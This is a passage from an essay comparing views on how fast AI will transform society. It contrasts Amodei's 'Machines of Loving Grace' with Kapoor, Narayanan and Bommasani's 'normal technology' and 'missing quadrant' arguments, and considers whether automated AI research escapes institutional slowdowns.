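Amodei distanced himself from religious language in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, named after a poem by Richard Brautigan. He used the word "Singularity" for the view that superhuman AI would transform the world in seconds or days, which he called false because he expected experiments, laws and human habits to slow the change. He also called it dangerous to see technological goals in essentially religious terms, and said he was put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets. He still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, and thought this might include a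 doubling of the human lifespan. A critic could fairly answer that, despite the difference in tone, the promise had hardly changed since Kurzweil.

### Transformative, at a human pace

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, about AI products that do not work. A year later they argued that AI was a "normal technology" like electricity, whose effects are large but take decades to spread. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which places them between those who expect superintelligence to remake society and those who defend the status quo.

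They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the idea that machines could do AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They disagree with the companies about what sets the speed of change. They think people and organisations do, because somebody has to redesign jobs, rewrite rules and decide whom to hold responsible. They also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want institutions reformed, and consider society's ability to absorb shocks the most neglected defence against AI's dangers.

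This position avoids the weakest part of each charge. Its holders can accept the Riemann proof without weakening their case, need no theory about anyone's faith or motives, and can still object to how much a few companies decide. The position is also consistent with the evidence from software, where AI multiplied the amount of code programmers wrote but increased the amount of software they released by much less.

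AI research itself is the harder case. Hospitals and courts change slowly because many people must agree, but an AI company needs hardly anyone's agreement to let its own models write its code and run its experiments. If open-ended research turns out to need human judgement for a long time, Kapoor and his colleagues will be right about AI laboratories too. If it does not, slow institutions would still delay AI's effects on the rest of society but would not slow AI's progress, and the gap between what AI could do and what society was ready for would grow faster than Kapoor and his colleagues expect.
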